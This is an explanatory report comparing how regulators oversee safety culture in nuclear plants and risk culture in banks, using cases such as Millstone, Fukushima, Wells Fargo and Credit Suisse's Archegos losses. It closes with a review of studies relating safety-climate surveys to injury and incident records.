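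INPO's secrecy is harder to judge. Staff may speak more openly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, and INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems. But people who live near a badly rated plant can't see its grade, and outside researchers can't check whether grades predict accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has also questioned whether inspectors who depend on the industry's money can be impartial.

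### How the NRC checks culture

The NRC's 2011 policy statement on safety culture sets out what the agency expects of every company it licenses. It defines safety culture much as INSAG does and lists nine traits of a good one, including a questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns. The NRC and the industry later added a tenth, on decision-making. But the statement is not a regulation, and no rule requires plants to assess their culture routinely.

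Inspectors look for cultural causes behind ordinary faults. Suppose a technician leaves a valve closed after maintenance, and the inspector finds that the crew skipped a check because their schedule left no time for it. The inspector records the closed valve as a finding and poor work planning as its "cross-cutting aspect", meaning a weakness that could affect many parts of the plant. According to the NRC, one cross-cutting aspect has little effect, but further problems bring closer attention.

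| Plant's performance | What the NRC does about its culture |
|---|---|
| Normal | Labels cultural causes of findings; may ask for a self-assessment if the same theme persists for 18 months |
| Slightly worse | Checks that the plant considered culture when it analysed its own failures |
| Degraded | May ask for an independent assessment if the plant missed a cultural cause |
| Repeated or multiple serious problems | Expects an assessment by an outside party, and carries out its own |

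The NRC added these steps after Davis-Besse, hoping to notice cultural problems earlier. But the most thorough assessments still come last, after a plant's performance has fallen a long way, and they depend on inspectors first finding enough smaller faults.

### Protecting staff at Millstone

Workers can take a concern directly to the NRC, and federal rules forbid their employer to punish them for it. If a company dismisses someone for raising a concern, the Labor Department can order it to reinstate them. These protections didn't work well at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in the early 1990s. George Galatis, a senior engineer, objected that the plant was moving hot fuel into a storage pool in a way that its licence didn't allow. He spent years pressing the company, Northeast Utilities, and eventually petitioned the NRC. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996.

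All three of Millstone's reactors were out of service by the end of that month. In October the NRC issued an unusual order requiring Northeast Utilities to produce a plan for dealing with employees' concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an independent group to oversee it. The group interviewed and surveyed staff, and reported its findings to both the NRC and the company. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the third never did.

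The order linked the restart to how Northeast Utilities treated people who raised concerns. Managers could no longer leave retaliation to the lawyers, because it could delay a restart worth far more than a typical fine. The order also gave staff someone outside the company to talk to. It is less clear whether the improvement would have lasted without this pressure, because managers knew that outsiders were watching them.

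The NRC also has to protect its own dissenters. Its employees can raise concerns informally under an open-door policy, put an objection to a document on record, or ask for a high-level review of a differing professional opinion.

### Who can shut down a reactor

Nuclear operators learn a rule called conservative decision-making. When they aren't sure what is happening, they should choose the option with the wider margin of safety, even if a riskier one is allowed. Under the NRC's guidance, people who want to go ahead must show that it is safe to do so, as the FAA's rule on dispatchers requires for flights.

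A licensed operator in an American control room has the authority and the duty to shut down the reactor if its safety is in doubt. The operator doesn't need a manager's permission. Restarting takes longer and involves more people, because staff first have to find out why the reactor stopped. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at $40 per megawatt-hour, a day's shutdown costs nearly $1 million in sales.

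Training prepares operators to use their authority to shut down a reactor. The NRC requires them to pass written and practical examinations. A typical course includes at least 200 hours in a simulator, followed by 40 or more hours each year. In the simulator, operators can practise shutdowns many times without the cost of a real one.

Each plant's licence lists essential equipment and how long the reactor may run without it, so supervisors don't have to decide whether the risk justifies the expense of shutting down. At a typical plant, if both emergency generators fail, the crew has two hours to repair one before it must start shutting down the reactor.

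The authority to shut down a reactor doesn't prevent every accident. The Chernobyl crew pressed the emergency button, but by then inserting the faulty control rods probably made matters worse. At Three Mile Island the reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but its core melted because fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops. A shutdown is only safe if the equipment that should make the plant safe afterwards also works.

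### Better results since 1980

By most measures, American plants run far better than they did when INPO began. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but by the 2000s most went a year without an unplanned automatic shutdown. The NRC's count of significant events fell from roughly one per reactor a year in the late 1980s to a small fraction of that by 2000. Workers' radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. Plants also produced more electricity, as Claims Journal reports. Reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island, and the industry used more than 90 per cent of its capacity in the three years to 2010.

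These figures are at least evidence that safety and output don't always conflict. Fewer faults mean fewer interruptions, so much of what INPO recommends is also profitable.

It is hard to say how much peer review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) contributed to the improvement at American plants. Owners had a commercial reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns whether or not they cared about safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules after 1979, control rooms and simulators improved, and operators gained experience. Some troubled plants closed for good, which raised the average among those still running. Every plant belonged to INPO, so there is no group of similar American plants without peer review. Studies of staff surveys and of plants sold into competitive markets offer some comparisons, but neither kind isolates INPO's effect.

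The figures also measure the wrong thing if the main worry is a meltdown. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1980 without one. When an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with about 95 per cent confidence, which here means less than one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years. The record therefore can't rule out a rate of one every 16 years in a fleet of 95 reactors. The NRC's benchmark is no more than one per 10,000 reactor-years. Davis-Besse also gives reason for caution, because INPO was inspecting the plant throughout the years when acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

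### Fukushima and an obliging regulator

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The reactors that were running shut down as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and switchgear, and three cores melted over the next few days. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible there, but it asked for further study and did not strengthen the plant's defences in time.

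Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission on the Fukushima accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former government adviser. In July 2012 the commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that regulators had avoided imposing rules that would have been expensive for operators or might have helped opponents in court. In the 1990s, officials had asked the companies to draft reasons why they didn't need to prepare for a long loss of power.

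The National Academies cite a later analysis by the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson that lists other weaknesses at the regulator. It had too few staff and too little technical expertise, was slow to act on credible warnings, and relied too much on backup systems. A formally independent regulator could have the same faults, so moving it out of the ministry would not have been enough.

Kurokawa's introduction to the English edition went further and described the disaster as "Made in Japan", blaming habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that this excused the people who had made particular decisions. The survival of the Onagawa plant supports their objection. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, in the same country and under the same regulator, but its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea. TEPCO had built Fukushima Daiichi's reactors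 on ground about 10 metres above the sea, after digging away part of a much higher cliff. National culture can't explain that difference. Onagawa's owner may have had a better safety culture, or one engineer may have persuaded the company to build higher in the 1960s.

Fukushima also complicates the case for peer review. Before the accident, Japanese companies inspected one another's plants, but they had no regulator willing to close a plant over what those inspections might find. Japan replaced its regulator in 2012, and the industry set up a new peer-review body modelled on INPO.

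### Fewer American inspections from 2026

The United States has since begun to reduce its own oversight. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up licensing, and an executive order in May 2025 required the NRC to remove unnecessary burdens. On 25 March 2026 the NRC approved changes to its inspections. Together with changes made a year earlier and others planned for security, these cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by citing the plants' improved performance since 2000. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the revisions the most substantial since the inspection system began in 2000 and puts the cut in resources for security inspections at about 50 per cent.

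*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that by 2028 plant owners will take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a revision meant to greatly reduce the time spent on each staff disagreement. A faster review may encourage staff to use the programme if it is just as thorough, but the NRC will need to show that disagreements haven't become easier to dismiss.

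One reasonable argument for fewer inspections is that inspectors could spend less time on trivial faults and look harder at dangerous ones. Plants have also earned some trust through their good record. But inspections may be one reason for that record, in which case it is weak evidence that plants need fewer of them. The NRC also changed the test that decides which faults inspectors write up. Its checks on culture depend on those findings, so a plant could have fewer cultural warnings on file, and appear to have improved, only because inspectors recorded fewer faults.

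The cuts are part of a larger programme. In September 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting its licensing and oversight rules for both existing and new plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). That month, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman that counts 27 sets of rule changes and asks whether anyone has properly assessed their combined effect on safety. The NRC has told its staff to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028. Staff will review the NRC's agreement with INPO only after that, although INPO's inspectors will already be working alongside a regulator that visits plants less often.

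## Supervision of risk culture in banks

Safety culture is harder to maintain in banks than in airlines or nuclear plants. Reckless pilots risk their own lives, and a company whose reactor melts down loses an expensive asset. When a bank fails, much of the loss may fall on customers, other banks and taxpayers, and the people who took the risks may have collected their bonuses years earlier. A careful bank can lose business to a less careful one, and banks often sell new products before anyone has learned how to control their risks. Companies that build frontier AI also compete hard, change their products quickly and expose outsiders to risk, so banking may be the closest of the three comparisons.

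### Four indicators of risk culture

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. When it published guidance for supervisors on assessing risk culture, the FSB (2014) called weaknesses in that culture "a root cause of the global financial crisis". The guidance sets out four indicators: tone from the top, accountability, effective communication and challenge, and incentives.

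Suppose a lending team wants to approve a large loan to a property developer with a history of missed payments. A supervisor might judge the tone from the top by asking when executives last turned down profitable business, and accountability by asking who will have to answer for the loan if it goes bad. To assess challenge, the supervisor might find out whether a risk manager objected and whether the objection changed the terms. To assess incentives, the supervisor might check whether the team's bonuses depend on the size of the loan or on its repayment.

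Unlike a capital requirement, these indicators have no pass mark. Julie Dickson, the Canadian supervisor who chaired the FSB group on supervision, saw their value in helping supervisors intervene early, before bad habits take hold. Intervening early means criticising a bank while it is still making money, when its directors have the least reason to listen, as the Commonwealth Bank inquiry found.

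### Risk managers who can refuse

Most large banks use the three lines model. Traders and lenders take risks and have the first duty to control them. Separate risk and compliance managers set limits and check that the traders and lenders stay within them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. This is meant to prevent anyone who would earn a bonus from a deal from deciding alone whether it is too dangerous.

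The role of chief risk officer works badly if its holder reports only to an executive who wants the deals. Many banks therefore give the risk officer direct access to the board, which helps warnings reach someone with authority. In 2014 a US regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued standards meant to raise risk officers' standing, according to the trade magazine Utah Banker (2014). The article also cites a survey in which nearly 90 per cent of participants agreed that leaders put core values above profit growth, but 30 per cent did not agree that managers' actions consistently matched what they said about risk. Finding out whether banks with stronger risk officers lose less money requires statistical studies.

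### A named manager for each risk

After the 2008 crisis, British regulators found it hard to hold executives responsible for decisions that had passed through several committees. The government introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016 to address this. Regulators approve people before they take up senior posts, and each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Each year banks must also certify that less senior employees who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs.

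A manager who receives a warning knows that a regulator may later ask what they did about it. Some will deal with the problem, but others may commission another review so that the record looks reasonable whatever happens.

In 2018 regulators imposed the first penalty under the regime, fining Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a recent recruit. Because Staley was fined but kept his job, employees could reasonably have concluded either that it was safe to write such a letter or that it was not.

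### Bonuses that banks can take back

A bonus usually rewards one year's profit, but a bad loan may take several years to show a loss. Regulators therefore require banks to hold back part of senior staff's bonuses. If a loss or misconduct comes to light, the bank can cancel the unpaid part (malus) or demand the return of money it has already paid (clawback). In October 2025 British regulators cut the longest deferral period for senior managers from eight years to four, partly to help banks in London compete for staff.

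The threat of lower pay affects decisions only if staff expect the bank to carry it out. On paper, Credit Suisse's pay scheme took account of risk. But *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), a report by the Swiss financial supervisor FINMA, found that excessive risks and misconduct had very little effect on what people earned. Over ten years the bank lost a total of 2.1 billion Swiss francs and awarded more than 33 billion in variable pay. It set the amount of variable pay mainly by looking at its competitors, and shareholders approved the pay reports every year. FINMA's guidelines called for smaller bonuses in bad years, but a bank could depart from them if it explained why.

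### Psychologists in the boardroom

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began examining behaviour directly in 2010. VoxEU reports that it hired organisational psychologists and experts in change management. Most examinations start because supervisors are already worried. The team spends about two months on documents, surveys and interviews with board members, according to FINSIA, a professional body for the finance industry. Then it sits in on a board meeting to see how the members treat one another.

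De Nederlandsche Bank's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 book about its first 52 assessments, reports serious problems at more than half of the boards. Some had a dominant chief executive whom nobody contradicted, and others settled matters informally, which made the official process pointless. In a few cases, board members lost their jobs. The proportion is weak evidence about boards in general, because the supervisors mostly chose institutions that worried them.

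In *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), the central bank looked back at 19 banks. Boards prepared better for decisions than they had before 2015, but at about half of the banks, risk managers and other control staff were still too little involved in them. One bank had put risk management high on its agenda, but its leaders gave attention only to commercial successes, not to staff who had blocked dangerous business, so employees concluded that sales mattered more. About half of the banks were optimistic about their own risk culture, and critical discussion was even scarcer at those banks.

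Supervisors who sit in on meetings get evidence that a bank can't easily produce in a document, although directors may behave better when a psychologist is present. An independent evaluation was favourable, but it collected the opinions of experts, officials and board members at nine institutions, which can't establish whether the examinations prevented losses. The findings on each bank are also confidential.

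Even the Dutch supervisors doubt how much they can achieve by discussing culture. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at the central bank, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is wary of focusing too much on culture and prefers to look at how governance affects behaviour. His former colleague Mirea Raaijmakers, who wrote the 2015 book's chapters on the method, told Starling Insights that people have to "feel the pain in order to really change".

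### Wells Fargo's asset cap

To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded by barring the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018) puts at $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could still take deposits and make loans as long as its total assets stayed below the cap.

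The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains its order against the bank. Wells Fargo had put growth first without managing all its main risks, and its weak risk management had kept serious compliance failures from being reported to the board. The order therefore required better oversight by directors, separate and independent reporting lines, and outside reviews of the improvements. Every director had to sign it, and the bank agreed to replace four of them within the year.

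A bank can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's assets became more expensive the longer the bank took to satisfy the regulator, because its competitors kept growing. Only the Federal Reserve could lift the cap. The order that tied the Millstone nuclear plant's restart to its treatment of staff worked similarly.

The cap lasted more than seven years. The Federal Reserve lifted it on 3 June 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment. Wells Fargo (2025) announced a special award for employees the same day. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the rest of the order ended in March 2026, once the bank had shown that the improvements worked and completed a second outside review. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited management, the board and strict supervision, according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on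 Wells Fargo* (2025).

This is good evidence that a limit on growth can keep a board focused on risk management for years. It is weaker evidence about culture, because the Federal Reserve was judging its own remedy and the outside reviews are not public. Other regulators also continued to penalise the bank. A June 2025 letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists several penalties, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest.

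### Rewards for whistleblowers

American law also encourages employees to bypass their managers and report directly to a regulator. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewards people whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. By 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2 billion. A large reward can compensate someone for losing a career, which protection from retaliation often fails to do.

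Studies suggest that paying people to report fraud exposes more of it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the cases in healthcare, where a law rewards people who expose fraud against the government, and 14 per cent in industries where that law did not apply. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

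Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that first faced paid whistleblowers under the 2010 act with companies that already faced them under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares. Accounting fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies relative to the others. Any such estimate is uncertain because researchers only see fraud that somebody detects. But more whistleblowing should raise the number of detected cases, so a fall is fairly persuasive evidence of deterrence.

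Employers worried that rewards would lead staff to bypass internal reporting channels. According to the SEC, about four in five of the insiders who received awards had raised the matter internally first, though this figure excludes people whose tips earned no award. A more serious limitation is that the SEC pays only for evidence of a broken law, so someone who reports a colleague for taking a foolish but legal risk cannot earn a reward.

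### How Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on one client

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager who had entered a guilty plea to wire fraud on behalf of an earlier fund. It bought swaps from several banks. These contracts paid Archegos if particular shares rose and cost it money if they fell. Each bank took a deposit, called margin, to cover its losses if Archegos couldn't pay. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut the deposit on new swaps from about 20 per cent of their value to 7.5 per cent, after Archegos said another bank required a smaller deposit.

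The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars. On a $100 million position, the deposit would be $7.5 million. If the shares doubled in price, the same $7.5 million would have to protect the bank on a $200 million position, where a 10 per cent fall would mean a $20 million loss.

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), written by a law firm that the bank's board hired, draws on more than 80 interviews. The table traces the warnings that the report describes. "Potential exposure" is an estimate of what the bank could lose if the client defaulted, and a stress test estimates the loss in a market crash.

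| Date | Warning | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was more than ten times its $20 million limit | The business said it was comfortable with the deposits |
| July to September 2020 | The stress test showed a loss of $828 million, against a limit of $250 million | Switched to a milder test, which Archegos also failed |
| September 2020 | A new oversight committee discussed Archegos | Set no deadline and did not discuss it again for nearly six months |
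| Early 2021 | Risk managers lowered Archegos's credit rating | Raised both of its limits |
| February 2021 | Risk managers suggested asking for another $1 billion | Obtained $500 million, most of it money the bank already held |
| 8 March 2021 | The committee heard that Archegos's swap positions were four times those of the next-largest client | Decided to seek stricter terms, or $250 million if that failed |
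| 11 to 19 March 2021 | Archegos ignored the proposed terms | Paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its spare deposits |

Archegos defaulted on 26 March. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer had first heard of the problem two days earlier, as far as either could recall.

Credit Suisse had almost every control that supervisors recommend. Prime Services, the business that dealt with Archegos, had its own risk unit, and independent risk managers set the limits. An analyst on the independent team warned a superior that the Prime Services unit was short of people and run by "a salesperson learning the role". The unit's new head had previously looked after Archegos as a client. When the independent risk managers wanted Archegos to put up more money, the business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the risk managers settled for less.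 A client could exceed a limit for months and keep trading, whereas an American flight dispatcher can stop a flight by withholding a signature.

Some staff had a partial excuse. In January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, and both the business and the risk managers distrusted the new figures. Their distrust doesn't explain how they responded to the stress tests. The bank had created the oversight committee in response to an earlier failure, a $214 million loss on a different hedge fund in March 2020.

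Neither of the two executives who ran Prime Services believed he was responsible for its American swaps. Britain's regime is meant to close such gaps in responsibility, and it had applied since 2016 to the two British subsidiaries that held the swaps on their books. A senior risk officer in Britain approved a temporary increase in one subsidiary's risk limit without comment. British regulators fined the subsidiaries £87 million in 2023, well after the losses.

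The lawyers found no fraud or ill intent by the bank's staff. An employee worried about the limits could not have expected an SEC reward for reporting colleagues who had merely been too accommodating.

### Two more years of reform

Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* (2021) reports that the bank dismissed several people after Archegos and recovered pay from some of them. The bank's new chairman, António Horta-Osório, told all employees to think of themselves as risk managers first and promoted a "speak-up culture", but resigned after an internal investigation into his conduct. By the end of 2022 the bank had replaced 11 of the 13 members of its executive board.

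The Swiss supervisor FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and told the bank to fix 382 problems, 113 of them high-risk or critical. Credit Suisse formally dealt with the weaknesses, but it usually adjusted a particular process without looking for the cause or checking whether other departments had the same fault. Similar problems then appeared elsewhere in the bank.

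In March 2023 customers withdrew their money from Credit Suisse so fast that the bank nearly became insolvent, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to its rival UBS. Credit Suisse had met its capital and liquidity requirements, but years of scandals had weakened customers' trust, and they left when several American banks got into difficulty. Poor risk culture was therefore one of several causes, along with volatile profits and a strategy that kept changing.

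FINMA argues that it lacked the necessary powers. It could not fine the bank, publicise most of its cases or rely on a senior managers regime, and FINMA (2024) also says it needed to be able to intervene earlier. As the supervisor, FINMA has an obvious interest in this explanation. The Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) blames the bank's management for the crisis but also criticises FINMA for relaxing capital requirements. Archegos is another reason for caution about FINMA's explanation, because British regulators already had most of these powers over the companies that held the swaps.

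The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) sets out measures the government proposed in August 2026, including a senior managers regime for banks with at least 250 employees, clawback for top managers at the most important banks, and fines. The Swiss Bankers Association objected that one bank's crisis did not justify stricter rules for all the others, according to WealthBriefingAsia's *Regulation Proposals Fail To Calm Swiss Banks' Worries* (2026).

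### Paperwork and the lighter rules of 2025 and 2026

Britain is simplifying the regime that Switzerland wants to copy. Large firms told the government that annual certification meant thousands of separate assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes plans to remove certification from the law, leave any replacement to regulators, and let banks fill some senior posts without prior approval. The government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden. The first rule changes took effect in April 2026, but the larger ones need legislation.

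Most of those who complained would save money from the change, but the records at Credit Suisse support their complaint. The bank produced reviews, ratings and minutes about Archegos for a year, and none of them led anyone to reduce the risk. British regulators reply that they can cut the paperwork and still hold individuals responsible. This is plausible for annual certificates, which seldom affect a particular decision. The government also plans to repeal the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities. The regulators' argument is less convincing there, because a clear statement might have settled who was in charge of the American swaps at Credit Suisse.

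The European Central Bank (ECB) has also retreated from detailed guidance. The ECB says it will replace its draft guide on governance and risk culture with a report on good practices, planned for early 2027. Frank Elderson, who announced the review of the ECB's guidance (Starling Insights, *ECB Seeks to Simplify Guidance*, 2026), had written the foreword to the Dutch central bank's book on supervising culture.

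American regulators have gone further. In October 2025 two of them proposed limiting most formal criticism of banks to problems that could cause material financial harm. The following month the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to give excessive attention to processes and documentation. An examiner following that instruction could still have objected to Credit Suisse's exposure to Archegos in July 2020, when the stress test showed losses of more than three times the limit, but would have found it harder to object that February, when the bank put a salesman in charge of the risk unit.

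## Studies comparing culture with accident and misconduct records

Accident inquiries start from a disaster, but surveys and company records also cover organisations where nothing went wrong. Researchers can therefore use them to check whether organisations with better cultures usually have better records. They do, but the link is only moderate. The evidence is much stronger for everyday injuries than for disasters, and it does not establish how much of the difference in records is due to culture.

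### Climate scores and injuries

Most of these studies measure safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about the priority safety gets. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined 90 studies of safety at work and reported the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Here, −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which injuries fall as climate scores rise, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

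Across 27 samples with 27,639 people, individuals' views of their workplace's safety climate had a correlation of −0.14 with accidents and injuries. Across 13 samples of whole teams or companies, 421 groups in all, the correlation was −0.39. Luck probably explains part of the gap, because one worker at a careless site may go years without an injury, but a careless site with 200 workers will almost certainly have some.

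The same analysis found more accidents in groups under greater work pressure (0.33) and no clear relationship between accidents and what individuals knew about safety (−0.11). Both figures come from only three samples.

The same people often rated the safety climate and reported the injuries. In the studies of individuals, 92 per cent of the safety measures were self-reported. This could inflate the link between climate and injuries, because a worker who resents the company may rate its climate badly and also remember more injuries. If it did, the link should be weaker in studies that used medical or government records, but Christian and colleagues found that it was stronger. For individuals it was −0.20 with official records and −0.13 with self-reports. For groups it was −0.42 with official records and −0.21 with self-reports, although only two samples of groups used self-reports.

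### Injuries also change the scores

Many studies can't rule out reverse causation, in which injuries lower safety climate scores, because they compare workers' current views of the climate with injuries over the past year. Seeing a colleague lose a finger in March, for example, could lead a worker to say in a June survey that managers don't care about safety.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies by whether they measured safety climate before or after the injuries. In 11 samples with 448 groups, climate scores had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries. In 10 samples with 251 groups, they had a correlation of −0.29 with past injuries. The scores were therefore slightly more strongly related to past injuries than to later ones.

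Beus and colleagues call that difference very small, and it reversed for questions about managers' commitment to safety, where the correlation was −0.30 with later injuries and −0.22 with past ones. An earlier analysis by Sharon Clarke also found the opposite order, though it mixed data on individuals with data on groups. Safety culture and injuries probably influence each other.

Even when a survey comes before the injuries, a low score doesn't show that poor culture caused them. A site with dangerous machinery will tend to have injuries both before and after the survey, and the earlier ones will have lowered its score. The score then predicts the later injuries even if the culture didn't cause them. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare sites that had similar injury records before the survey.

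Some questionnaires make the problem worse by asking how dangerous the job is. An offshore driller might answer "very" even if the managers are excellent. In Beus and colleagues' data, answers about job risk correlated at −0.47 with past injuries, a stronger correlation than for safety climate as a whole, although this came from only 28 groups.

They also found that scores predicted injuries less well as more time passed after the survey. A company that surveys its staff every three years may be relying on results that no longer apply.

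### Two invented sites

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. The square of −0.24 is 0.058, so differences in climate account for about 6 per cent of the variation between groups in later injuries. The rest comes from other factors, including machinery, the type of work and luck.

In a hypothetical industry, sites average 10 injuries a year with a standard deviation of 4, so about two-thirds have between 6 and 14. The climate score at one site, Ashby, is one standard deviation above the average, and the score at another, Benton, is one below.

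- Ashby's expected injuries: 10 − (0.24 × 4) = about 9
- Benton's expected injuries: 10 + (0.24 × 4) = about 11

If injuries follow a normal distribution, Benton would still have the better year about 36 per cent of the time. An inspector who had only the climate scores would therefore often misjudge which site was more dangerous. With the stronger correlation of −0.39, this would happen about 27 per cent of the time.

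If climate caused the whole difference of about two injuries, raising 1,000 sites like Benton to Ashby's level would prevent about 1,900 injuries a year. So if the link is causal, an industry can have good reason to improve safety climate even though climate only weakly predicts injuries at a single site.

### American fire departments

In *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, Geczik, Lee and colleagues (2024) analysed two surveys of US fire departments and reported odds ratios. The odds of injury are the number of people injured divided by the number not injured. An odds ratio of 0.95 means that the odds are 5 per cent lower for each extra point on the climate scale, which ran to 100 in this study.

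The first survey covered 275 departments in 2017 and 2018. The odds ratio for injury was 0.95 for supervisors' support for safety and 0.98 for management's commitment to it. About 17 per cent of respondents had been injured in the previous year. The figure would be roughly 14 per cent in a department that scored one standard deviation (about four points) better on supervisors' support.

The second survey covered 170 departments in 2019 and 2020. The odds ratio for management's commitment was again 0.98, at the edge of statistical significance. For supervisors' support it was 0.99, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.02, so the data were consistent with no link.

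A third factor, such as the type of department, can create a link between management's commitment and injuries. In the first survey, volunteer departments rated management's commitment 11 points higher than career departments did, and 9 per cent of their members had been injured, compared with 18 per cent in career departments. But volunteer departments answer far fewer calls, so their members have fewer chances to get hurt. When Geczik and colleagues took the type of department into account, the link with management's commitment in the first survey disappeared. The injuries had also happened before the survey, so they may have affected the ratings, which could explain any link that remained.

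### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have better records for this kind of test, because regulators and the industry measure many things besides injuries. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed staff at 63 sites in the summer of 2010, covering 97 per cent of the operating plants in the United States. Two of the three researchers work for the NRC and one for INPO. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people per site, and 2,876 gave usable answers to questions on topics such as management's commitment, training and willingness to raise concerns. The table gives the correlations between a site's average score and some of its results that year and the next.

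| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Morrow and colleagues tested the overall score against 11 measures in each year, and 13 of the 22 correlations were significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant correlation, so the general pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence. Individual results are less dependable. For example, staff ratings of training correlated at −0.46 with shutdowns in 2010 but only −0.09 in 2011.

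Some of the 2010 shutdowns happened before the survey and may have influenced the answers. The 2011 results avoid that problem, but old equipment at a plant could have lowered morale in 2010 and caused shutdowns in both years.

The lack of a clear link with injuries matters because many other studies use injuries to judge culture. The 2011 figure narrowly missed statistical significance, so a weak link may exist. But a plant can prevent falls and cuts without looking after its reactor equally well. Unplanned shutdowns are closer to the danger that worries the public, but they are also an imperfect measure because a careful operator may shut down a reactor that a careless one would keep running.

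Catherine Hausman (2014) used nuclear records to study how commercial pressure affects safety. From the late 1990s, regulated electricity companies sold about half of America's reactors to companies that had to compete on price, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes in safety at the plants that were sold with changes at the others over the same years, to exclude improvements that all plants shared, such as better equipment. For example, if shutdowns fell by 40 per cent at the sold plants and 30 per cent at the others, only the extra 10 points would count in favour of the sales.

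Hausman found no evidence that safety got worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved. One likely reason is that shutdowns cost the new owners money. This is good evidence against the view that competition always harms safety. But the NRC inspected both groups throughout, so the study doesn't show what competition would do without a strong regulator. Its measures, which include fires and workers' radiation exposure, also reveal little about the risk of a meltdown.

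### When a better culture has a worse record

Suppose one factory has 40 dangerous incidents a year and its staff report 80 per cent of them. Another has 60, but its staff are afraid and report only 30 per cent. The first factory records 32 incidents and the second records 18, so anyone who judges them by their records will wrongly conclude that the second is safer.

In a study of medication errors published in 1996, Amy Edmondson, who studies teamwork at Harvard, found that among eight hospital units, those with better leadership had more errors on record. She had expected them to make fewer. An observer who didn't know the survey results found that staff in these units talked about mistakes more openly, so they may have reported more of the errors they made. Eight units are too few to establish a general rule, but this explanation is plausible and applies to any record that depends on people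 admitting mistakes.

Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 review by Congress's audit office which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses in the United States went unreported. The reasons included fear of discipline and the loss of bonuses for a clean record.

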